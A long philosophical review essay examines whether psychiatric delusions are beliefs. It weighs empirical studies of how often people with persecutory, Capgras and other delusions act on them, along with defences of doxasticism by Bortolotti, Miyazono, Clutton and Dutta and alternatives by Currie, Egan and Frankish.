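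In *Safety behaviors maintain persecutory ideation in individuals with psychotic disorders*, Schönig, Lincoln and Krkovic (2026) studied 64 people in Hamburg who had a psychotic disorder and persecutory thoughts, though not always full delusions. All but five had done something to protect themselves (a "safety behaviour") in the previous month. For a week, participants carried a smartphone that prompted them ten times a day to rate their persecutory thoughts, feelings and safety behaviours. When someone's persecutory thoughts were stronger than usual for them, they tended to report more safety behaviour at the next prompt, on average about 80 minutes later. The effect was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.16), and participants missed a third of the prompts, but it also appeared among those whose scores made delusions likely. Unlike a question about the past month, the repeated prompts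 show that the thought came before the action.

Fear may explain part of this behaviour. Use of safety behaviours at the start of the study correlated more strongly with anxiety (0.69) than with persecutory thoughts (0.47). A person can also fear something they only imagine, like the person who clings to the bars of a safe cage. Still, someone who stays indoors for weeks to avoid an attack behaves much more like a person who believes they are in danger than like one who only imagines it.

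Schönig and colleagues also found an effect in the other direction, with more safety behaviour predicting stronger persecutory thoughts at the next prompt. The usual explanation is that people who avoid what they fear don't find out that it was safe. Schönig and colleagues also cite a virtual reality experiment with 30 patients, in which those who dropped their safety behaviours became less convinced of their delusions. If this explanation is right, delusions resist evidence partly because people act on them. Critics use that resistance to argue that delusions aren't beliefs.

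| Study | People | Who reported the behaviour | Share who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wessely and colleagues | 83 inpatients | The patients | 60% |
| Wessely and colleagues | 59 of the same patients | Informants, main delusion only | 47% |
| Wessely and colleagues | 59 of the same patients | Informants, any delusion | 76% |
| Patel | 77 patients with schizophrenia | The patients | 66% |
| Verma | 56 inpatients with schizophrenia | The patients | 61% |
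| Schönig and colleagues | 64 people with persecutory thoughts | The participants, safety behaviours only | 92% |

The rates for inpatients probably exceed those for people with delusions in general, since people often end up in hospital because of something they did. On the other hand, the London and Hamburg researchers asked about a single month, so their rates may leave out people who had acted on their delusions earlier.

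### Violence

Violence is one of the less common ways of acting on a delusion, though it gets the most attention. Of the 59 London patients with informants, 17 had shown minor violence before admission and two had been seriously violent. Patients whom the clinicians judged to have acted on a delusion were no more likely than the others to have been violent. According to the summary of later research in *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026), most people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders are never violent, drug and alcohol problems account for much of the extra risk, and persecutory delusions lead to violence mainly through anger. In Verma's study, patients who acted on their delusions reported anger more often (15 of 34) than those who did not (1 of 22).

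The figures for misidentification delusions, such as Capgras, look more alarming. In *Psychiatric, neurological and medical aspects of misidentification syndromes*, Förstl, Almeida and colleagues (1991) reviewed 260 published case reports, 174 of which concerned the Capgras delusion. The patient had been violent in 46 of the 260 cases (18 per cent). In *Dangerous Delusions*, Noordhof cites this review and de Pauw and Szulecka (1988) for the claim that nearly one fifth of people with such delusions were violent as a result.

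Published cases are weak evidence of how often people with delusions of misidentification become violent. De Pauw and Szulecka reviewed earlier reports of violence and added four cases of their own, so their paper could not yield a rate. Förstl and colleagues did count cases, but only those that doctors had chosen to publish, and a patient who attacks his stepfather is more likely to be written up than one who is only puzzled by him. In *Dangerous Delusions?*, Dinwiddie and Yutzy (1993) argue that biased selection and reporting are enough to explain the apparent link between misidentification and violence. Selection is a bigger problem in a group of 29 forensic psychiatry patients they mention. Of these patients, 45 per cent had acted violently in association with their delusions, but forensic services see people largely because they have been violent or broken the law.

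### Living with an impostor

Case reports cannot establish how often people act on their delusions, but one good case is enough to refute the claim that they never do. Noordhof collects several. Patients with the Capgras delusion have attacked and even killed supposed impostors, and one searched his stepfather's head for batteries and microfilm. A man who thought he had a second head, belonging to his wife's suspected lover, shot at it. A mother who thought her daughter was an impostor refused food because she feared it was poisoned.

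Other people with the Capgras delusion accept the impostor calmly, and some do so while still acting on the delusion in other ways. One man spoke gently to the woman he took for an impostor and seemed pleased to see her. But he also quizzed her about her past, went out once to look for his real wife, and urged the woman to come to the police station with him to report his wife missing.

Another man believed that his wife was a former colleague whom he disliked. He was willing to leave hospital and let her look after him, which seems at odds with that belief. But when she tried to kiss him, he got angry and brandished his walking stick, and he later told his doctor that his wife would not have liked another woman kissing him. Someone who had only seen him go home would have counted him among the patients who do not act on their delusions. A delusion may affect behaviour only in certain situations,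 and an interview about the past month will miss that effect if none of those situations has come up.

Behaviour can also seem to result from a delusion when it doesn't. People with the Cotard delusion, the delusion that one is dead, may stop eating, washing and speaking, and may not react to painful stimuli, all of which fits with being dead. But severe depression, which often accompanies the delusion, can also make people stop eating, washing and speaking, so the delusion may contribute little to the behaviour.

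### Double bookkeeping

Bleuler gave many examples of double bookkeeping in 1911 but did not define it. Parnas, Urfer-Parnas and Stephensen (2020), in *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum*, trace similar observations back to the French psychiatrists Philippe Pinel and Jean-Étienne Esquirol. On their view, the patient lives in two realities at once, the ordinary world that everyone shares and a private one that may violate the laws of nature and logic and often seems to the patient truer and more profound. They distinguish this from ordinary inconsistency, such as favouring both equal redistribution of wealth and unrestricted capitalism.

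In one example, a patient says the nurses are poisoning him but gladly eats the food. In another, a patient claimed that CIA agents had surrounded the hospital and were waiting to kill him, then went out to a kiosk and bought an ice cream, apparently undisturbed. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers had such behaviour in mind when he called patients' attitude to their delusions "peculiarly inconsequent at times".

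The same team later interviewed 25 people from psychiatric services around Copenhagen about the experience for *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder* (Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas, 2023). Of these, 24 had schizophrenia and one had the related schizotypal disorder. The interviews lasted one to four hours. In all but one of them, the person described living in two realities, and in the remaining case the researchers could not tell. For 18 people, the second reality was another dimension or a deeper layer of the world, which they reached through their voices, visions or delusions. For the other six, it was more like a private world inside their own heads.

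Most participants kept the two realities apart and saw no contradiction between them. One said they had always lived in two parallel worlds, one in which "the table is a table" and one with visions and voices, and could easily tell them apart. During calmer periods, participants did not usually act on their psychotic experiences in the shared world. In acute phases, they sometimes confused the two realities. Parnas and colleagues likewise say that double bookkeeping is clearest in stable patients or early in the illness, and that acutely psychotic patients may act on their delusions. A person can therefore have a delusion for years without acting on it, and then act on it for a fortnight.

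The interviews are good evidence of how stable patients describe their experience, but weaker evidence of how often they act on their delusions. Stephensen and colleagues did not count actions, and they excluded people who were acutely ill or agitated, had a forensic status or were subject to coercive measures. This removed many of those most likely to have acted on a delusion. They had also published their theory before the interviews and planned the interviews around the two realities.

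Keeping realities separate may also take effort. Stephensen and colleagues quote the legal scholar Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia and compares her life to two trains on parallel tracks. She describes struggling to stop them from colliding. One participant said that living on two tracks takes a lot of time and energy. If people must work to keep a delusion out of their daily lives, the delusion would presumably affect what they do once they stopped. Such a delusion looks more like a disposition to act that the person is holding back than like an idle fantasy. The man with the ice cream, however, did not seem to be making any such effort.

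### One world or two

Double bookkeeping seems to be much rarer in delusional disorder, a condition in which people have lasting delusions but few or no hallucinations and otherwise function fairly normally. Parnas and colleagues compare two patients who thought their tap water was toxic. A woman with delusional disorder complained repeatedly to her doctor and the authorities, had the water inspected several times, and came to believe in a conspiracy that included the mayor. A man with schizophrenia contacted nobody and stored his water in special containers in "fresh air" before drinking it or cooking with it.

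Parnas and colleagues use the two patients to show how differently people can treat the same idea, but both patients acted on it. The man treated his water every time he needed some, which is more than many people do about beliefs they sincerely hold. He did not try to convince anyone else.

Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard reviewed 46 cases published by the psychiatrists who first described delusional disorder (*Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*, 2026). They found double bookkeeping in only one, and they think a psychiatrist today would probably place that patient on the schizophrenia spectrum. In their view, people with delusional disorder live in a single world, where they look for proof and want others to accept it. The researchers think many people with schizophrenia see no need for proof and often do not act on their delusions, because those delusions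 are not really about the shared world.

The contrast is plausible, but a count of classical cases cannot establish it. The early psychiatrists published these cases to illustrate delusional disorder, so they had reason to leave out anyone who seemed to live in both a delusional world and the real one. Modern criteria create a similar problem. The DSM-5 says that the behaviour of people with delusional disorder is not obviously bizarre and their functioning is not markedly impaired, so someone whose delusion leads to very strange behaviour is less likely to get this diagnosis. The differences in behaviour that researchers find between diagnoses are therefore partly a result of the criteria.

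### Loss of motivation

Many people with schizophrenia lose motivation. They start fewer things, see fewer people and enjoy less, which psychiatrists call negative symptoms. Someone who does little in general will probably do little about people he believes are persecuting him, so loss of motivation is an obvious excusing condition for not acting on a delusion.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues cite several studies in which people with delusional disorder, who persistently pursue their delusions, had less severe negative symptoms than people with schizophrenia. But the two groups also differ in double bookkeeping, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether negative symptoms or double bookkeeping keeps people with schizophrenia from acting.

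Schönig and colleagues measured negative symptoms with a questionnaire, and persecutory thoughts still correlated with safety behaviours after they controlled for those symptoms. They are therefore unlikely to have simply mistaken apathy for fearful avoidance. However, none of these studies compared patients who were equally convinced of similar delusions but differed in motivation, so we can't conclude from them whether apathy stops people acting on their delusions.

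The individual cases suggest that apathy explains some kinds of inaction but not others. Searching for a missing wife or writing to the police takes effort, and an apathetic person may well not bother. But staying in the hospital takes less effort than going out for an ice cream, and a patient who feared assassins would also have reason to stay in. Apathy should have kept that patient indoors. He might have stopped caring whether he lived, but it would be odd for someone that indifferent to still want an ice cream. Apathy also does little to explain why a patient would gladly eat supposedly poisoned food. Double bookkeeping describes these two cases better than apathy does, although it is less clear that it explains them.

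### How much action to expect

Before we can say that someone failed to act on a delusion, we need some idea of what acting on it would involve. This is easy when someone believes their food is poisoned, but much harder for the London patient whose main delusion was that thoughts entered his mind from spaces in the air. The delusion may have caused his unusual behaviour, but the clinicians could not connect the two and had to class him as not acting on it. The same problem arises, less severely, with Bleuler's patients who claimed to be kings and emperors, and with the woman who says she is the queen.

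Bleuler also described patients whose actions revealed their delusions after they seemed to have recovered. According to Parnas and colleagues, one was a professor who had apparently corrected his delusions but dedicated his latest scientific treatise to the mistress he had imagined. Another went on writing "Lord" after his signature. Going only by what these men told their doctors, we would conclude that their delusions had gone.

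Some delusions therefore do guide action. In most of these samples, a majority of the patients reported acting on a delusion, and the case reports include actions, such as searching a man's head for batteries, that are very hard to explain in any other way. There is also good evidence that some delusions do not guide action, at least in some people some of the time. The man with the ice cream is the best example, because the usual explanations for why someone doesn't act on a belief fit him so badly.

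Whether delusions guide action less than ordinary beliefs do depends on which beliefs we compare them with. A rate of 60 per cent is high compared with beliefs in general, most of which have no visible effect in a given month. But patients chose the delusion that mattered most to them, and many of these delusions were about serious threats. We would expect almost anyone without a psychotic illness who was sure that the neighbours meant to kill them to act on it within a month, so 60 per cent is low compared with ordinary beliefs of that kind. None of these researchers asked people the same questions about their ordinary convictions, so the size of the gap is unknown, though it would be surprising if there were none.

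Even if delusions guide action less than comparable beliefs on average, this would not help the critic much. Every delusion might guide action a little less, or most might guide it normally and a minority hardly at all. The cases point to the second possibility. If so, the critic can claim only that some delusions do not guide action, which supports weak anti-doxasticism at most.

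## The case that delusions are beliefs

The man who claimed that CIA agents were waiting outside to kill him, and then went out for an ice cream, is a hard case for anyone who thinks that all delusions are beliefs. A defender of doxasticism could concede that his delusion is not a belief and point to the many patients who do act on theirs. Most defenders instead argue that a delusion can be a belief even if the person does not act on it, though they disagree about why.

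The view that delusions are beliefs has a presumption in its favour, because patients say that they believe their delusions. Miyazono and Bortolotti mention LA-O, a woman who denied that her left hand belonged to her. They say that if she were asked, she would say she believed this and was not just imagining it. In *The typology problem and the doxastic approach to delusions*, López-Silva (2016) describes asking a similar question of a patient who claimed to talk to Elvis Presley every morning. The patient replied, "what do you mean? Of course! I'm not inventing it!" It would also be hard to say what was wrong with LA-O if she only imagined that the hand was someone else's, since healthy people imagine much stranger things. But people can be wrong about their own states of mind, and critics think that a patient's failure to act on a delusion shows that he is wrong about believing it.

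### Ordinary beliefs fail too

Lisa Bortolotti's defence, often called the parity defence, compares delusions with the beliefs of people who have no delusions:

1. Many ordinary beliefs fail to guide action in circumstances where they are relevant.
2. They are beliefs all the same.
3. So failing to guide action in such circumstances does not stop a delusion from being a belief.

Bortolotti and Miyazono support the first premise with psychological research on everyday hypocrisy, which they take to show that double bookkeeping is not confined to delusions. López-Silva gives the example of someone who believes in a God who looks after people but acts as though there were none. *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bortolotti 2011) replies to critics of her book on the subject and accuses them of a double standard, because they deny that delusions are beliefs on the basis of failings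 that they forgive in everyone else.

Critics can avoid the double standard by applying the same strict test for belief to everyone, as a few already do with religion and superstition. That is hard to accept if the test must also exclude everything people say sincerely but fail to live by, including their opinions about exercise and saving for old age.

Rajeev Dutta agrees with Bortolotti's conclusion but makes a better objection in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*. He distinguishes failing to act on a delusion from acting in a way that is inappropriate given the delusion. Bleuler's self-proclaimed pope, for example, helped to manure the fields, which goes beyond neglecting his papal duties.

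Bortolotti can answer that hypocrites also act against what they believe. Someone who thinks that flying is wrong may fly to Spain every summer. But the traveller gets a holiday, and most of the harm falls on other people. The man in the ice cream case got only an ice cream, at what he should have regarded as a serious risk of being shot. Ordinary people, such as smokers, do take deadly risks for small pleasures, but usually when the harm is distant or uncertain. It is hard to think of a healthy person who sincerely says that there are gunmen at the door and then walks out past them for a snack. The parity argument therefore works well against the claim that any failure to act disqualifies a state from being a belief, but less well for the most extreme failures, because few ordinary beliefs fail so badly to guide action.

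López-Silva suggests that a delusion that does not guide action might still be a belief, though an abnormal one, just as penguins are birds even though they cannot fly. Biologists have other grounds for classing penguins as birds, such as anatomy and ancestry, so the comparison requires other grounds for classing delusions as beliefs. Bortolotti classes them as beliefs because the person endorses the claim. She says people usually show endorsement by reporting the belief with conviction, giving reasons for it and acting on it in the relevant circumstances. A patient who does the first two but not the third endorses the claim to some extent, and Bortolotti thinks this is enough for belief in typical cases. She allows that some delusions are borderline, because the person hardly endorses them, and that thoughts a patient reports but disowns are not beliefs at all.

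Bortolotti accepts that delusions are typically more irrational than other beliefs, or irrational in more ways. To explain why the patient eats the supposedly poisoned food, she points to depression, flat emotions and fluctuating motivation, which are common in the disorders that produce delusions and might keep a believer from acting. In the hardest cases, then, her defence relies on excusing the patient's failure to act on the belief.

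### Blocked dispositions

Bayne and Pacherie (2005), in *In Defence of the Doxastic Conception of Delusions*, were arguing against the philosopher Gregory Currie, who holds that delusions are imaginings that people mistake for beliefs. They borrowed Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief. Their defence, which Noordhof gives in a different form, goes roughly like this:

1. A person who has the dispositions typical of a belief has that belief, even if something keeps the dispositions from showing.
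2. People who do not act on their delusions have these dispositions, and something keeps them from showing.
3. So these people believe their delusions.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, argues that Bayne and Pacherie fail to distinguish two ways of explaining inaction. Suppose you ask me how your birthday plans are going, and I say nothing because the party is a surprise. I am still disposed to talk about the plans, but I hold back because you are there. Now suppose a man took a vow of silence twenty years ago and has kept it so long that he no longer tends to say what he thinks. His vow explains his silence, but he has lost the disposition to speak. Tumulty calls only the first kind of explanation an excuse.

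One of Bayne and Pacherie's suggestions is an excuse in this sense. A man with the Capgras delusion may keep quiet because he fears that doctors will commit him to a psychiatric hospital. Tumulty accepts this but points out that the fear is not enough by itself. A man who loved his wife and thought someone had kidnapped her would surely risk a few weeks in hospital to get her back, so the excuse works only if he also thinks he could not search for her from there.

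Loss of motivation is a more doubtful excuse. Tumulty compares it to a lack of fuel, which leaves an engine just as disposed to run once someone fills the tank. If motivation works like that, a patient could keep the belief and all its dispositions while doing nothing. But research on schizophrenia suggests that people sometimes lack motivation because they have trouble representing a benefit as important or keeping it in mind. A man who cannot keep in mind that his wife is in danger has lost part of the disposition itself. Tumulty concludes that lack of motivation is "unstable as a mere excuse" because the better it explains why a person never acts, the more likely it is that the disposition has gone.

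Miyazono and Bortolotti describe several ways in which schizophrenia might stop a person from acting on a belief, and Tumulty's distinction helps to sort them. People may doubt that they can do anything effective, or have nobody around them who would help. Those are good excuses, because they change what it makes sense for a believer to do. Conviction may also come and go, but that is a poor excuse, since someone whose conviction has lapsed may have temporarily stopped believing. Some delusions also leave a person little to do. Miyazono and Bortolotti observe that a woman who thinks she is dead can act dead, but cannot succeed in behaving as if she were dead.

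Noordhof has a more specific excuse for the Capgras delusion. The man's wife looks wrong to him, but his hearing is unaffected, so she may still sound like his wife. Everyone around him also insists that she is. Noordhof thinks the man can reject this evidence and still feel its effects, which may keep him from dwelling on the danger his real wife would be in. One could test this, since if Noordhof is right, the man should be warmer towards her on the telephone than when he looks at her in silence.

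### An excuse that always applies

Noordhof thinks a delusion could be a belief even if circumstances always kept it from playing a belief's role. This is compatible with Schwitzgebel's requirement that the state play that role for the person who has it, provided that having the relevant dispositions counts as playing the role.

If belief must guide action, then whether a person believes a delusion depends on that person's own dispositions to act. Some people with the Capgras delusion attack the supposed impostor. This is good evidence about them, but it does little to show that a man with the same delusion who treats his wife kindly is disposed to treat her any other way.

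An excuse for not acting on a belief can be real even if it is permanent. A paralysed woman who wants the glass of water by her bed cannot reach for it, but if she recovered, she would still believe it was there. The case is different if a man's excuse for never acting on his delusion is the illness itself, or the strange experiences that gave rise to the delusion, because removing these might well remove the delusion too. There would then be no situation in which he had the delusion, lacked the excuse and acted, so it is unclear what it would mean to say that he was disposed to act all along.

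A factor that always stops a patient from acting on a delusion can still excuse the inaction, provided it could be removed without changing the delusion itself. Fear of doctors meets this condition, and so does apathy if it only deprives the patient of the motivation to act. A diagnosis of schizophrenia, by itself, does not. Some patients keep a delusion apart from daily life for years and then act on it in an acute phase. This may mean that the disposition to act was there throughout, but it may equally mean that the acute illness created it.

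### Beliefs that do not do their job

Kengo Miyazono's defence is a reply to a broader argument than the one from action guidance. He and Bortolotti call it the argument from causal role:

1. Many delusions fail to play the causal roles distinctive of belief.
2. A mental state is a belief only if it plays those roles.
3. So many delusions are not beliefs.

Critics who use this argument can appeal to a delusion's combined failings instead of relying on action alone. Miyazono and Bortolotti use the points about motivation above to answer the first premise, but their more distinctive reply is to deny the second premise.

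One reason to accept the second premise is that we could hardly recognise a belief that did none of the things beliefs do. Miyazono and Bortolotti reply that this confuses what a thing is with how we detect it. If the thermometer breaks, we may not be able to tell how warm the room is, but the room still has a temperature.

Another reason is that creatures with very different brains might all have beliefs, and the role these beliefs play can seem to be the only thing they have in common. Miyazono and Bortolotti respond using the philosopher David Lewis's theory of pain. Lewis thought that a Martian with a hydraulic brain can be in pain, and so can a human whose pain does none of the usual things. The human counts as being in pain because he is in a type of physical state that normally plays the role of pain in his population. Miyazono and Bortolotti do not endorse this theory, but they use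 it to show that one can allow for very different brains without requiring every pain or belief to play the usual role.

Miyazono and Bortolotti prefer to define a belief by the function its evolutionary history gave it. A diseased kidney that filters nothing is still a kidney, because natural selection favoured earlier kidneys for filtering waste from the blood. Following Ramsey's comparison of beliefs to maps, they suggest that beliefs have the functions of representing the world more or less accurately and guiding action.

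Natural selection never worked on the thought that the nurses are poisoners, so the thought cannot have an evolved function directly. Miyazono and Bortolotti assign functions instead to the mechanisms that produce and use mental states. With this addition, the defence runs:

1. A state is a belief if the mechanisms that produce it have the function of producing beliefs, and the mechanisms that use it have the function of using them.
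2. The mechanisms that produce and use delusions are the ones that produce and use ordinary beliefs, though they may be working badly.
3. So delusions are beliefs.

Miyazono and Bortolotti support the second premise with evidence about how delusions are produced. Most people's skin responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar faces, reflecting their emotional response. This difference is missing in people with the Capgras delusion. They seem to recognise a face without the usual feeling, and the delusion is a reaction to that odd experience, much as ordinary beliefs are reactions to ordinary experiences. According to one influential theory of schizophrenia, abnormal dopamine signalling makes trivial events seem important, and the person forms the delusion while trying to explain why.

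Noordhof asks why a faulty mechanism should produce a faulty belief and not some other kind of state. The mechanism behind a delusion might even be one that normally produces something other than beliefs, and it might be in working order. An organ that does not filter blood properly could be a diseased kidney or a healthy stomach. Similarly, the man's thought about the CIA could have been a faulty belief or an imagining working normally, and we cannot tell which from the fact that it did not keep him indoors.

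The evidence about faces and dopamine is a partial answer, because people do not usually come to imagine things by trying to make sense of a disturbing experience. But how a state began may not settle what it is. In her reply to critics, Bortolotti herself points out that a state might start as an imagining and become a belief, or the reverse, and says that a state's effects matter at least as much as its causes.

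The more important question about action is which mechanisms use the delusion, and we cannot answer it with evidence about how delusions arise. If the man's planning uses the thought about the CIA but then goes wrong, the thought looks like a malfunctioning belief. If his planning never uses the thought, then the mechanisms that use ordinary beliefs do not use it, and the second premise is false in his case. His trip to the kiosk fits either description. Miyazono and Bortolotti themselves call it an open empirical issue whether delusions have the functions of belief.

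Bongiorno's *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* considers a bolder way to rule out a healthy imagining. On this theory, named after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, anyone who mentally represents a claim immediately comes to believe it. The man would then have believed in the agents as soon as he thought of them. But so would anyone who daydreamed about them, so a defender of doxasticism would still have to show that the man, unlike the daydreamer, went on believing.

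### Conscious judgement

Peter Clutton thinks the other defenders grant their critics too much. They accept that belief has necessary conditions of the kind critics list and then try to weaken them, whereas Clutton drops the conditions. In *A New Defence of Doxasticism about Delusions* (2018), he draws on the philosopher Uriah Kriegel to define beliefs by the type of experience they involve. When Clutton considers the claim that snow is white, he experiences a kind of mental assent to it, and in his view, believing the claim consists in having that experience.

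People believe things while they are asleep or thinking about something else, so the definition has to cover beliefs that nobody is experiencing at the moment. In Noordhof's statement of the view, to believe something is to be disposed to judge it to be so, immediately and consciously, whenever something prompts one to consider it. The defence is then short:

1. To believe a claim is to be disposed to judge consciously that it is so.
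2. People with delusions are disposed to judge consciously that their delusions are so.
3. So people with delusions believe them.

On this account, people with the Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse if they assent to this when the question comes up, even though some of them go on living with the supposed impostor and never report their real spouse missing. Clutton finds evidence in clinical reports, interviews and cognitive science that they do assent.

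Noordhof doubts that we can separate the experience of judging from its effects. If you feel convinced that the bridge you are crossing is about to collapse, you should at least become anxious and walk faster. Someone who claimed to feel this conviction but ambled across would make us wonder what they meant by "conviction". Clutton could reply that conviction normally causes fear and haste, but that illness can prevent it from doing so. This reply seems coherent, but it leaves us relying largely on what people say about their experience, and critics doubt that a patient's report can settle the matter.

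The definition also gives an odd result in the opposite case. Noordhof describes a man who does not think he believes his partner is unfaithful, yet finds himself anxious and checking her movements. Noordhof says the man does believe it. Clutton has to say he does not, if the man would sincerely judge that she was faithful whenever the question arose.

The second premise does not hold for every delusion either. López-Silva mentions patients who report their delusions with an "as if", which does not sound like assent. One such patient said it was as if his girlfriend could read his thoughts.

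Clutton considers the objection that delusions involve such a radical change in a person's experience of the world that they are nothing like typical beliefs. He answers that people might undergo this change and still assent in the usual way. But many patients in the Copenhagen interviews described a second reality alongside the shared one, which may complicate his answer. A man who assents to "agents are waiting to kill me" may be assenting to a claim about that second reality. He would then believe something, but perhaps not that agents are waiting to kill him in the shared reality.

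### Saying one thing and doing another

Dutta holds that delusions are beliefs of a kind that philosophers have tended to overlook. He borrows an example from the philosopher Susanna Rinard, in which a patient's chance of survival is 25 per cent, or 45 per cent if he believes that he will survive. The patient has a practical reason to believe that he will survive, although the evidence suggests that he will not. Dutta concludes that people can hold beliefs for practical or emotional reasons, and that such beliefs will be slow to respond to evidence. He defines a delusion as a belief of this sort that conflicts with the person's evidence and does the person more harm than good. Surprisingly, this definition rules out any delusion that is beneficial overall.

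None of this explains why someone might not act on a delusion, so Dutta adds that people hold beliefs in two compartments, one implicit and one explicit. Someone who believes a claim implicitly is disposed to treat it as true when acting without reflection. Someone who believes it explicitly is disposed to endorse it and defend it in argument. A person can hold a claim in one compartment and its opposite in the other, so there are four possible combinations.

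| Defends the delusion in argument | Acts on it without reflecting | Dutta's description |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Delusion without double bookkeeping |
| Yes | No | Double bookkeeping |
| No | Yes | Early stage of illness, or an ordinary inconsistency |
| No | No | Remission, or no delusion |

The man with the ice cream belongs in the second row. He explicitly believes that the CIA is waiting for him and implicitly believes that it is not. As an example of an ordinary inconsistency, Dutta gives Alex, a professor who sincerely argues that women are as intelligent as men but marks their essays more harshly when he knows who wrote them. The defence can be put like this:

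1. Someone who is disposed to endorse a claim and defend it in argument believes it explicitly, whatever they do without reflecting.
2. People who keep a delusion without acting on it are disposed to endorse it and defend it.
3. So they believe it explicitly.

This explains acting against a delusion better than the appeal to motivation does, because the man has a second belief, which guides him to the kiosk. It also fits the common observation that people's habits change more slowly than their opinions. But Dutta says that the compartments describe how beliefs function, not structures in the brain. Saying that the man implicitly believes he is safe is then close to saying that he unreflectively acts as if he were safe, which we already knew. A critic can also accept the whole table and say that what the man holds explicitly is an acceptance rather than a belief. Dutta calls it a belief because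 people reason from their delusions and sometimes act on them. One man confessed to the police that he had raped his former girlfriend, which she denied, but the man with the ice cream showed no sign of reasoning from his delusion or acting on it.

A second problem is that Dutta takes implicit beliefs to resist evidence and explicit beliefs to be more responsive to it, but in double bookkeeping the delusion is explicit and the sensible belief is implicit. Dutta says that the division is not absolute and that people can defend in argument what they came to believe for emotional reasons. That makes double bookkeeping possible, but it does not explain why the delusion so often remains explicit when explicit beliefs should be the most responsive to evidence.

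This explanation also depends heavily on the action being unreflective. A man might go out for an ice cream without thinking, but the patient who accuses the nurses gets meals several times a day and has many chances to reflect on what is in them. If he thinks it over and eats anyway, the distinction between the two compartments no longer explains what he does.

### How much action each defence requires

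These philosophers all deny that every belief must show in action. Bayne, Pacherie and Noordhof accept that a belief involves a disposition to act, which something may block, so they must show that even patients who do nothing have this disposition. Bortolotti sets a weaker requirement of the same kind, that a belief must be able to lead to action in some of the relevant circumstances. Dutta requires a disposition to act for implicit beliefs, but for explicit beliefs only a disposition to endorse and argue for them, which is a disposition to act if speech counts as action. Miyazono requires that beliefs have the function of guiding action, whether or not they perform it. A theory of belief modelled on Lewis's theory of pain would require only that beliefs as a kind typically guide action. Clutton requires no link to outward action.

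Suppose a patient would argue for his delusion all day but would never act on it in any other way, however much his motivation and circumstances improved. According to Miyazono, Clutton and Dutta, he could still believe it, but Noordhof would have to say that he did not.

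## The case that delusions are some other state

Anti-doxasticists can say that a patient who argues for his delusion but never acts on it does not believe it. They then have to say what state he is in. Noordhof suggests two tests for their answers. First, the way the proposed state normally works should explain the patient's inaction, and do so more naturally than a belief combined with an excuse for not acting on it. Second, a person in that state should strike us as having a delusion. Daydreaming about CIA agents passes the first test, since daydreamers do not hide from what they imagine, but it fails the second because nobody would call it a delusion.

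### Imagining mistaken for belief

Gregory Currie, who developed his view partly with Jon Jureidini, thinks that a man with the Capgras delusion imagines that an impostor has replaced his wife, and mistakenly believes that he believes it. He makes this mistake because he doesn't notice that he produced the thought himself. The thought seems to him to come from the world, usually because it follows an odd experience, such as seeing his wife's face and feeling nothing.

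People can imagine something while keeping conflicting beliefs in the background, and they return to those beliefs when the imagining ends. The man could therefore imagine an impostor without changing his belief about who is cooking dinner. According to *Imagination and delusion*, this is the main attraction of the view, because it helps explain why such a man may show little concern about his real wife.

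The added belief about what he believes creates a problem. If the man thinks he believes both that the woman is an impostor and that she is his wife, then as he sees it, he is contradicting himself. Noordhof asks why he does not try to resolve this. Perhaps something distracts him, but distraction could equally explain why a man who held two contradictory beliefs would not try to resolve them, and then there is no need to suppose that he is imagining. Currie's defenders might say that the belief about his belief is unconscious, but then it cannot explain why patients say they believe their delusions, which was the reason for adding it.

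Currie accepts that someone who thinks he believes a claim will probably end up believing it. *Imagination and delusion* makes the stronger claim that taking oneself to believe something seems to be enough for believing it, apart from exceptions such as self-deception. Currie's concession makes the view more plausible as an account of how some delusions start, since an imagining might become a belief over time. But it makes the view less useful for the man with the ice cream. If his imagining has already become a belief, we still have to explain why someone with that belief would walk to the kiosk.

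Bayne and Pacherie add that someone who cannot tell imaginings from beliefs should make this mistake often, yet many patients make it about only one topic. Currie can answer that only imaginings prompted by a powerful experience seem to come from outside. Noordhof wonders why the experience does not simply produce a badly supported belief. López-Silva, Núñez de Prado-Gordillo and Fernández-Castro object in *What are delusions?* that many patients give reasons for their delusions and try to convince other people, which we seldom do with things we only imagine.

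Lynn Stephens and George Graham keep the idea of a mistaken attitude towards one's own thoughts but drop the claim that the thoughts are imaginings. A delusion might involve a hunch, a foreboding or even a belief. The state counts as a delusion because the person identifies with it, clings to it despite strong considerations against it, and lacks insight into the harm this does them. Noordhof finds the last two conditions hard to combine, since the considerations against the delusion are the same harms the person lacks insight into. He also gives the example of a man who has the thought that worms are eating his bones. The man's distress and his telling people about it, despite the damage to his reputation, make sense if he takes the thought to be true but not if he only imagines it.

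### A hybrid of belief and imagining

Andy Egan proposes, without positing a second belief, that the state behind a delusion plays part of the role of belief and part of the role of imagining. He calls this state a bimagining. Beliefs respond to evidence, combine with other beliefs, guide action and cause feelings, but these features need not always occur together. We can picture a range of states from ordinary belief to ordinary imagining, with bimaginings somewhere in the middle. A man who bimagines that agents have surrounded the hospital could say so sincerely, as a believer would, and then calmly walk out of the building, as a daydreamer would.

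This fits the man well, but only because Egan designed the state for cases like his. Noordhof complains that we do not know what else a bimagining does, such as when it combines with a person's beliefs or how it affects the emotions. Before the man left the ward, we would have expected him to stay if he believed in the agents and to go out if he imagined them, but knowing that he bimagined them would not have helped us predict what he would do.

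Beliefs can also fail to have their usual effects for a while. The philosopher Amy Kind describes someone whose partner has just died and who hears a noise in the next room and briefly thinks it is her. We say that the news has not sunk in yet, without inventing a state between believing and imagining that the partner is dead. Egan could reply that grief of this kind fades, whereas some patients keep a delusion apart from their daily lives for years, and that such a stable pattern deserves its own name. That seems fair, but the name would explain more if the same mixture of effects also appeared elsewhere, for example in people who deceive themselves, because we could then learn from them what to expect of patients.

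### Two levels of belief

Keith Frankish divides belief into two levels rather than mixing it with imagining. Basic beliefs, which humans share with other animals, come in degrees, need not be conscious and show directly in behaviour. Second-level beliefs are commitments to treat a sentence as a premise in conscious reasoning. Frankish (2009), in *Superbelief and the supermind*, calls these commitments premising policies. They require language, so a dog cannot have them.

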